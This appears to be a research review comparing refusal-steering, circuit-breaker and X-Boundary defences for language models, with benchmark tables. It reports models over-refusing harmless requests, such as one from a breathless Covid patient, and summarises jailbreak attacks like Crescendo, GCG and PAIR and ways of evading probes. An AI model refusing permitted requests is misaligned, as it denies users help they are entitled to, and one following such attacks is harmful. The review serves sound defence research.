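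The argument for clamping a feature down assumes that the feature is inactive on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by multiplying the refusal feature's activation instead of fixing its value. Multiplying has no effect where the activation is zero. At a factor of 100, the MMLU score barely changed, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%. At 250, MMLU fell to 43.7%, and at 500 it fell to 1.8%, which is so far below chance that the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Ordinary exam questions must therefore activate the refusal feature, but too weakly to matter without amplification.

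### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The main experiment clamped feature 22373, and the appendices add a second refusal feature, 20528. The refusal rates below are for WildGuard's prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
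| 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| 22373 at 12, flagged prompts only | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered MMLU by 23 points. A clamp of 10 did not clearly help the model distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. The gap between its refusal rates for the two was 52 points without steering and 50 points at a clamp of 10. Feature 20528 widened the gap to 60 points, but MMLU still fell by 11 points.

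XSTest's unsafe prompts are blunt, and Phi-3 Mini already refused 90.5% of them without the clamp. Clamping at 12 raised this only to 94%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 21.6% to 45.6%.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Its average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% at a clamp of 10 and to 32.6% at 12. The written safety instruction without steering did slightly better, at 29.4%, but a second run under the same conditions gave 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge, so small differences on this test are not reliable evidence.

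### Why the benchmark scores fell

Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, including marketing, where it dropped from 89% to 41%. Neither refusals nor sensitive subject matter explains these losses. High-school world history fell the most, from 81% to 27%. College mathematics lost only 5 points, but it started at 35%, not far above guessing.

Part of the MMLU loss may come from a bias toward option C rather than missing knowledge, since the steered model picked C much more often than any other letter. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K has no lettered options and its score fell even further.

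O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the choice of a refusal feature was the problem by clamping feature 216, a feature for Western philosophy that they had found in the same refusal to explain Molotov cocktails. Clamping it could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model attributed the characters to the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing", and when asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, it discussed sabotage as a critique of reason.

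Clamping the philosophy feature to 12 also changed refusals, though the feature has no obvious connection to safety. In a sample of 250 WildGuard prompts, refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 58% to 34%, and refusals of safe ones rose from 6% to 30%. The classifier may have misread some philosophical digressions as refusals. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from this way of steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability. One control feature is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the result does make it hard to attribute the damage to refusal alone.

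### A usable range that ends abruptly

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, this time testing the clamp in finer steps. Clamping again raised refusals and lowered accuracy. The table shows the results for their better feature, number 28305. Its clamp values are not comparable with Phi-3 Mini's because each SAE has its own scale.

| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
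|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |

With the clamp at 1.5, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 points and it lost little capability. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3.0 added 2 points to that refusal rate, but the model lost nearly all its ability to solve word problems. MMLU fell by only 6 points over the same range, so an operator who tuned the clamp on MMLU could have missed the loss.

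Low clamps also looked promising against GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Clamping both refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 reduced the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%. The model's MMLU score fell by 3 points and its GSM8K score did not fall. But O'Brien and colleagues optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so they did not test attacks adapted to the defence.

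PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's replies, was much harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 at 4 reduced its success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. Reducing the rate to 10% required a clamp of 12, which caused the accuracy losses described above. The PAIR test used one feature and the GCG test used two, which may explain some of the difference.

A further experiment applied the clamp only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This kept about three-quarters of the gain in unsafe refusals and removed most of the damage, as the last row of the Phi-3 Mini table shows. The gain shrank because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because WildGuard's creators made both the classifier and the test prompts. An attacker could also try to fool the classifier, and if that succeeded, the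 clamp would not switch on.

### Steering tone and style

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic tried to reduce social bias in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by steering its features. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as unpredictable off-target effects, a loss of coherence at extreme strengths, and large differences in effectiveness between features. The loss of coherence suggests that only moderate strengths were usable. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the study as a warning that a description of the texts in which a feature is active can be a poor guide to what steering it will do.

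Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes the desired behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish the two, and computes a value for each feature. They used 14 descriptions, such as "humorous", "concise" and "misleading", and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

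On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64% with no request for a behaviour, 66% when the prompt asked for the behaviour, and 46% with Auto Steer. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the figures were 86%, 87% and 73%. Compared with the untouched models, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the small model and 12 on the large one. A judge model's ratings of coherence, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.6 to 2.2 for the small model and from 4.9 to 3.9 for the large one.

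The losses depended heavily on the behaviour. Steering the 8B model to be concise or diplomatic left its accuracy at 61%, whereas steering it to be humorous cut accuracy to 32% and steering it to be educational cut it to 25%. Some of these errors are formatting errors, because the study counted any answer without the required tag as wrong.

Prompting did so well on accuracy partly because it changed the models' behaviour so little. On the judge's scale for the target behaviour, prompting raised the 8B model's average from 2.8 to 3.0 and left the 70B model's at 3.1, while Auto Steer raised them to 3.3 and 3.6. The study also used the feature values that Auto Steer supplied and did not search for gentler ones, so it is good evidence of the tool's side effects at those values but weaker evidence for Sprejer and colleagues' view that feature steering faces a fundamental trade-off.

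### AxBench and a reply

Most comparisons of steering methods had been small until Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested them on hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

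$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any scale scores 0. A method therefore can't make up for ruined text by forcing the concept in more strongly.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, prompting averaged 0.89, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, averaged 0.62. SAE features averaged 0.17, below the simpler difference in means, at 0.24. Increasing the strength of any steering method lowered its instruction-following rating. Wu and colleagues added the features' decoder directions instead of clamping the features, but the two edits have the same form at tokens where a feature is inactive.

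Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor score partly reflects its feature labels. An automated system wrote these labels, which often described single words rather than broader ideas. They also tried picking the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples. This greatly improved detection but left the steering score at 0.16, so a feature that detects a concept well is not necessarily good at producing it.

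Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that better feature selection recovers much of the lost performance. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and clamped each feature at a strength chosen for it. SAE steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

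Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, whereas they chose a separate strength for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. The improvement therefore probably comes more from feature selection than from the separate strengths, though Jørgensen and Hansen also tested each strength on more answers. Keeping only the 50 best matches also makes the task easier, because it favours concepts that the SAE happens to represent well. A safety team usually starts from a particular hazard and may find no feature that represents it well. Neither study tests knowledge or refusals, so the reply shows that SAE features can steer more effectively, but not that they preserve a model's other abilities.

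### Restoring what a jailbreak switches off

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) choose features by how a jailbreak changes their values. They compare feature values between a harmful request alone and the same request inside a jailbreak text, looking only at the request's tokens. The request's words are identical in both versions, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. They then use a statistical test over about 2,000 such pairs to keep the features that shift consistently in one direction.

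In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the 25 top-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and most fell silent. The jailbreak seems to work partly by switching off features that the plain request switches on. The defence puts them back by adding the average shift $\Delta_i$, times a strength $\alpha$, to each feature in the selected set $S$. Because each feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its value, the whole edit reduces to

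$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i d_i$$

The sum is the same for every token, so operators can compute it once and don't need to run the SAE. The method then amounts to adding a fixed vector to the activations, with the SAE used only to determine that vector.

Assogba and colleagues compared clamping sparse autoencoder features with steering by a plain difference in means at the same layer, on four models and twelve jailbreaks. They scored safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. For each method, they report the safest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points.

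| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | SAE features | Written reminder | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

The SAE features clearly outperformed the difference in means on Llama and Qwen, but the two performed about equally on Gemma-2-9B. The written reminder, which tells the model to answer responsibly, did even better on Llama, with almost no collateral damage. The input filter, OpenAI's moderation service, screens prompts before the model receives them. It gave the highest safety score on every model and does not change the model, but the comparison does not count harmless prompts that it might block.

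Within the 10-point limit, MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points on every model. The largest drop, 7 to 9 points, was on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. In a separate test on OR-Bench, compliance with harmless requests declined more slowly than IFEval scores as safety rose.

Without the limit, safety scores reached about 99 on all four models, but the answers to harmful requests became mostly unreadable. On Qwen, IFEval fell from 80% to 30%, while MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 73.4%. A high MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a steered model still works.

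Against PAIR, the unedited models had safety scores of 17 to 22. Clamping SAE features raised these to 25 to 36 within the 10-point limit, slightly below the input filter's 36 to 39. With a 25-point limit, three models reached 63 to 68 and Gemma-2-9B reached 34. Clamping can therefore score higher than the filter, but only if the operator accepts considerable damage.

### Zeroing harmful features and boosting refusal

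*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses some SAE features and boosts others. For each prompt, the method first lets the model begin an answer without steering and calculates which features contribute most to that opening. It then sets those features to zero for the whole answer and boosts a fixed set of refusal features over the first few tokens. Each refusal feature must be more active in refusals than in both ordinary and unsafe answers.

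The test set has 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as laundering money through a film's crowdfunding campaign. Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them. A version of O'Brien and colleagues' method lowered this to 65.0%, but the model openly refused only 2.3% of the requests and produced degenerate text on 19%. With REINS, the model gave harmful answers to 26.3% of the requests, openly refused 63.7%, and produced degenerate text on 2.7%.

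Both edits contributed. Zeroing alone cut harmful answers but rarely produced a clear refusal. Boosting alone produced more refusals, but the model still gave many harmful answers.

When applied to every prompt, REINS lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on graduate-level science questions. It also increased refusals of harmless requests similar to the harmful ones. A measure of unintended changes to the model's output reached 26.4%, compared with 6.2% for the version of O'Brien and colleagues' method.

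The likely reason REINS changes harmless text, which its heavy use of zeroing should leave alone, is that it picks the features that support whatever answer the model has begun. On a harmless prompt, these are active features of a harmless answer, so setting them to zero changes the text. When Ding and colleagues added a gate that applies REINS only to prompts with a harmful pattern of features, unintended changes fell to 0.1% and harmful answers stayed at 26.7%.

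The safety gains come from favourable conditions. Qwen3.5-4B-Base lacks the later training that teaches chat models to refuse, and Ding and colleagues revised the disguised requests until it answered most of them. A chat model would probably give far fewer harmful answers to begin with, so it would have less to gain from clamping.

### Features, strength, number and layer

The best evidence about why some SAE methods do less damage is about how they choose features. On Llama-3.1-8B, Assogba and colleagues removed parts of their selection procedure one at a time. Comparing whole prompts instead of matched tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and so did skipping the statistical test. Without either step, the edit made the model safe but nearly useless. O'Brien and colleagues drew their 52 candidate features from a single refusal, and only 8 of them raised refusals of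 unsafe prompts by more than 6 points.

Assogba and colleagues attribute some earlier failures to steering only a handful of features, and found that their own defence often needed tens or hundreds. Spreading the edit over more features could reduce the side effects. Moving 12 units along one direction covers the same distance as moving 1.2 units along each of 100 perpendicular directions. If a benign feature has a cosine of 0.3 with just one of the edited directions, the first edit shifts it by 3.6 units and the second by 0.36. The benefit disappears if the benign feature overlaps with many of the hundred directions. It also depends on moving each feature less. O'Brien and colleagues kept the clamp value at 12 when they went from one feature to two, and MMLU fell almost to the level of guessing.

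The effect of layer choice is still unclear. O'Brien and colleagues steered after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, whereas Assogba and colleagues steered near the middle of each model and tried only neighbouring layers. O'Brien and colleagues chose that layer because its SAE had the lowest training loss. That may be a poor reason, since Assogba and colleagues compared 13 SAEs at the same layer and found that those with more accurate reconstruction did not reliably steer better.

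Differences in intervention strength probably explain much of the contrast in the main results. Assogba and colleagues' modest losses come from settings chosen to keep losses within a limit, and their strongest settings did as much damage as O'Brien and colleagues' clamp at 12. At a clamp of 1.5, O'Brien and colleagues' method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only 2 points and raised its refusals of unsafe prompts by 13 points. The two studies used different prompts and different measures of safety, so these figures don't show which method is better for the same loss of capability.

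## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting

Steering and clamping usually apply the same edit to all text, so much of their damage falls on harmless text. Representation rerouting trains the model to change its activations on harmful text and keep them the same otherwise. Its damage depends on how well the training examples separate harmful text from harmless. Rerouting barely lowers scores on standard accuracy tests, but it makes models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters.

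### The training procedure

Zou and colleagues begin with two copies of a chat model and keep one frozen as a reference. To the other they attach low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to the existing weights, and they train only the adapters. This made training more stable and preserved ordinary behaviour better than changing the weights directly.

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful set, which consists of short harmful requests and answers that comply with them. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely matched the test requests in HarmBench. The retain set contains UltraChat (a collection of instructional conversations), XSTest and, for Llama-3, extra refusal examples.

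At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch from both sets, runs the text through both copies of the model, and compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write $h$ for an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ for the matching one in the trained copy. On harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h, h')\big)$$

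The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a harmful answer originally produces the activation $(5, 0)$. Before training, both copies produce this activation, so the loss is 1. If the trained copy's activation moves to $(3, 4)$, the loss falls to 0.6, and at $(0, 5)$ it reaches 0. Moving further, to $(-3, 4)$, would leave the loss at 0, because ReLU turns the cosine of −0.6 into zero.

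On retained text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

This is a stricter condition than keeping the cosine at 1, since it also penalises changes in length. The algorithm adds the two losses with weights that change during training. At step $t$ out of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

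For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The weights therefore start near 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 and 5. Early steps mainly disrupt harmful text, and later ones put more weight on keeping ordinary text intact. A full run takes about 20 minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

Any activation perpendicular to the original harmful one satisfies the formula, whether it leads to a refusal or to gibberish. The formula also places no constraint on text that belongs to neither set. A harmless question about poisons may resemble the harmful examples more than it resembles an UltraChat conversation, in which case the model is likely to reroute it too.

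Rerouting spreads to similar text. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that protection in a new category depended largely on how similar that category was to the training category. This spread is useful when the similar text is harmful, but it presumably affects similar harmless text too.

### Keeping the model's refusals

Llama-3 already refuses most plainly harmful requests. A training example that pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer may therefore activate the model's refusal mechanism, and training could then disrupt that mechanism instead of the model's representations of harmful content. To reduce this risk, Zou and colleagues include harmful answers without the requests that led to them and add refusals to the retain set.

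Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered average attack success over six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6%. It also lowered the score on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade open-ended answers out of ten, from 8.0 to 7.7, so tuning the defence on attack success alone would have favoured the version that did more damage.

### RMU, the predecessor

Rerouting developed out of RMU, a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. With $u$ for the random vector and $c$ for a large constant, its loss is

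$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h' - c\,u \rVert$$

RMU's constant needs extensive tuning, while the cosine loss has no such constant. RMU is also more restrictive, because activations must have a large length and point in one particular direction, whereas rerouting lets them point in any perpendicular direction. That may be why rerouting is gentler, but Zou and colleagues observed that rerouted activations often become much longer too, even though no term in the loss encourages this.

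On Llama-3-8B, training with an RMU-style loss failed to converge. On Mistral-7B it worked, and average attack success was lower than with rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but so was the MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The RMU-style loss therefore gave Mistral more protection but did more damage, so this result doesn't show that either loss is better overall.

### The original cost figures

The table shows Zou and colleagues' main results. The Open LLM average covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Average attack success covers nine kinds of attack as well as requests made without any attack. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

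| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Rerouted | Mistral-7B | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Refusals on WildChat | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Average attack success | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

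The accuracy losses are much smaller than those from clamping a refusal feature. HellaSwag is a partial exception. Accuracy on it drops by about two points on both models, which barely shows in the averages.

For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested a Mistral model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training against known attacks. It scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, refused 10.6% of the WildChat requests, and still complied with 31.7% of harmful requests on average. This comparison makes rerouting look somewhat better than it should, because the adversarially trained model had not received all the earlier training that the rerouted Mistral model had.

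The WildChat result needs more careful interpretation than the accuracy scores. Of the 500 non-toxic English requests in the sample, the original Llama-3-8B refused 11 and the rerouted version refused 31. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. For the rerouted models they also used perplexity, because these models can answer a harmless request with gibberish that contains none of those phrases. They noted that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

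### Probes that only read activations

If a harmful answer leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations, a developer could detect the pattern and stop the answer without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this alternative with probes, small classifiers that read activations. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same harmful and retained examples that they used for rerouting. Each probe checked every generated token, and if it flagged even one, a refusal message replaced the answer.

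Any classifier can catch more harm by raising more false alarms. To keep the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model did. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five settings.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: WildChat refusals | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Mistral-7B: WildChat refusals | Mistral-7B: attack success |
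|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 32.6 | 2.0 | 80.6 |
| Linear probe | 6.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Neural-network probe | 6.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Rerouting | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

Rerouting did better overall than the probes on both models. The neural-network probe was close on Mistral, where it did slightly better than rerouting against hand-written jailbreaks and against attacks that optimise the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. The probes' real disadvantage may be larger, because none of the attacks were designed to fool them, and an attacker who knew about a probe could optimise against it.

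A probe leaves the original model's answer unchanged unless it raises a flag, so false alarms are the only damage it can do. The table doesn't show this advantage. Rerouting can alter any answer slightly, as the HellaSwag scores suggest. The thresholds also matched refusal rates only on ordinary traffic, so a probe and a rerouted model that refuse the same number of WildChat requests could behave very differently on borderline ones.

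An outside researcher had publicly predicted, with 70% confidence, that carefully built probes would match rerouting given the same data. After a day of experiments with the released code, the researcher accepted that the prediction was wrong and judged the linear probes reasonable. The researcher still expected probes to match rerouting if someone tuned them as thoroughly, and preferred classifiers because they are easier to control. The same experiments suggested that the rerouted Llama-3 rarely broke off in the middle of a harmful answer and far more often refused from the start, which makes it in effect a strong classifier of harmful prompts.

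A defence that responds mostly to the prompt will sometimes treat a harmless question as harmful because it sounds alarming. A defence that acts only once a harmful answer is under way would avoid this side effect.

### The dispute over over-refusal

A few days after the circuit-breaker models were released, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a test on OR-Bench prompts. The original Llama-3 refused 4% of the prompts, and the rerouted one refused 38.5%. A reader asked how this fitted with the low refusal rate on WildChat, so tbenthompson, one of the testers, ran both tests on the same five models. The WildChat sample had 200 non-toxic English requests.

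| Model | Refusals on WildChat (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3, rerouted | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On WildChat, rerouting added only seven refusals, which was close to Zou and colleagues' own result. On OR-Bench, the rerouted Llama-3 refused more than four times as often as any other model, including Claude 3 Opus, which refused most often on WildChat.

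The two tests count different things as refusals. tbenthompson read the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most had little to do with danger. The Claude models declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters, which GPT-4o wrote, and sometimes asked for clarification instead of attempting the task. The judge model also wrongly labelled some answers as refusals. The comparison with Claude 3 Opus is therefore a poor defence of rerouting, because much of the gap comes from a different policy on copyright, not a lower rate of false alarms about harm.

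The two sets of prompts also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Cui and colleagues made the OR-Bench prompts by rewriting toxic requests, so nearly every one closely resembles a harmful request. A participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* suggested that WildChat is more like UltraChat, on which rerouting explicitly preserves the model's representations.

Both results can be right. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests are borderline, and rerouting raises the refusal rate on these from 4% to 38.5% without changing refusals of other requests. The overall refusal rate would then rise by $0.02 \times 34.5 \approx 0.7$ percentage points, which would probably not show up in a sample of 200. But if half of a toxicologist's or crime novelist's requests were borderline, the refusal rate for that user would rise by about 17 points.

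tbenthompson suspected that the rerouted model had begun to react to alarming words instead of judging the whole request. It refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who deals drugs and likes guns, to which the original model replied with sympathy. Even on WildChat, it declined to name two websites for downloading free ebooks, where the original model mentioned Project Gutenberg.

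Others in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* disagreed. One argued that the rerouted model was "far from being just a regex" (a simple search for forbidden words), since it correctly refused harmful requests translated into French and "how can I put my boss to sleep forever", which contains no alarming words. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the hypothesis. But a model can recognise harm without alarming words and still overreact when they appear, so the two sets of examples are compatible.

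Another participant doubted that these refusals were a flaw, arguing that a request to install Python "without unauthorized access" is odd enough that refusing it does no great harm. That may be fair for contrived prompts, but it's much harder to accept when the person being refused can barely breathe.

Zou and colleagues can fairly claim that rerouting leaves ordinary use largely intact, since both WildChat tests support this. The OR-Bench figure is also less extreme than the other models in the table make it look. Cui and colleagues report refusal rates of 49% for an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 73% for Claude 2.1 on their full set, so people have used commercial products that were more cautious than the rerouted model.

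The critics can fairly say that a low WildChat figure does not show that rerouting is precise. tbenthompson distinguishes between which requests a model refuses and how well it keeps refusing them under attack. The easiest way to improve resistance to attacks is to make the model stricter, because a stricter model refuses more of everything. The improvement from rerouting looks less impressive once the extra refusals count against it, although tbenthompson still called the method a major step forward. Neither side measured how much of the protection came from the added strictness.

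### X-Boundary and borderline-safe activations

Lu and colleagues come close to answering that question, because they reduced the extra refusals while keeping almost all of the protection. They started from t-SNE plots of layer 10 of Llama-3-8B, where harmful and borderline-safe activations overlapped. Such plots can show overlap but can't measure it. Where the activations overlap, training that disrupts the harmful ones will also disrupt the harmless ones.

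Their method, X-Boundary, keeps the two losses from rerouting and adds a third. It uses pairs of examples. One member of each pair is a borderline-safe question with a helpful answer, and the other is a refusal of a harmful request. Write $h_b$ for the original model's activation on the borderline example and $h'_r$ for the trained model's activation on the refusal. The separation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_r, h_b)\big)$$

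The formula contains no harmful answers because it affects their activations indirectly. The retain set includes refusals of harmful requests, so training tends to move harmful activations onto the refusal activations. Pushing refusal activations away from borderline-safe ones then keeps harmful activations away from the borderline-safe ones too. In the earlier example, the harmful activation still leaves $(5, 0)$, but training now discourages it from moving to where the model represents a question about the effects of meth.

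The borderline examples came from OR-Bench's set of 80,000 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote helpful answers to them. Lu and colleagues used up to 500 of these examples per model and filtered out any that also appeared in the test. They added the same examples to the retain set so that training would directly preserve the model's activations on them.

All the defences in the comparison were trained on multi-turn attacks, so the circuit breakers are not the ones that Zou and colleagues released. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. ActorAttack is one of the study's three multi-turn attacks, HumanEval is a programming test, and the four middle columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts.

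| Defence | ActorAttack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 19.5 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 54.3 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 35.3 | 68.3 | 62.2 |
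| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 67.9 | 59.8 |

DPO teaches the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers, and gradient ascent makes harmful answers less probable. Both made the model refuse more harmless prompts, as did ordinary fine-tuning, so over-refusal isn't limited to methods that act on activations. Circuit breaking did the most damage on OR-Bench but not on the other three sets. It also preserved programming ability better than fine-tuning on refusals did.

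X-Boundary matched circuit breaking's resistance to ActorAttack without increasing OR-Bench refusals over the original model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, circuit breaking raised OR-Bench refusals to between 32% and 55%, while X-Boundary kept them between 4% and 10%. Attacks on these three models succeeded one or two percentage points more often with X-Boundary than with circuit breaking. Most of circuit breaking's extra refusals were therefore unnecessary for protection, at least against this attack.

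X-Boundary did worse on PHTest, where it roughly doubled refusals on three of the four models and nearly tripled them on the fourth. Unlike the PHTest prompts, the OR-Bench test prompts come from the same source as the borderline training examples, so the return to exactly 8% on OR-Bench is probably the most favourable result the method could show.

### Where the improvement came from

Lu and colleagues also built up the defence one component at a time. In these results for Llama-3-8B, each row adds one component to the row above.

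| Training | ActorAttack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful examples | 36.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| With multi-turn examples | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| With borderline-safe examples | 15.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| With the separation loss | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

The multi-turn examples caused most of the damage, roughly doubling refusals on all four sets or worse. Lu and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a multi-turn attack asks a series of questions that each look fairly innocent. Training a model to reroute the material that such questions draw out presumably makes it refuse more harmless questions too.

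Most of the reduction in refusals on OR-Bench came from adding borderline-safe examples to the retain set, which cut refusals from 36.0% to 11.7%. The separation loss removed another 3.7 points. The loss was more useful on the hand-written XSTest prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, borderline examples alone lowered XSTest refusals from 20.4% to 18.0%, and adding the separation loss lowered them to 10.4%. On Mistral-7B, refusals fell from 45.2% to 35.6% with the examples and to 19.2% with the loss added. The separation loss therefore seems to generalise more reliably than extra data alone to prompts unlike the training examples.

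According to Lu and colleagues, more borderline data cannot replace the separation loss, because too much of it weakens the defence. In one experiment without the loss, 500 borderline examples left attack success almost unchanged. That result can't hold for every model, because Lu and colleagues also chose 500 examples for Llama-3-8B, and attack success in the third row above is only 15.0%.

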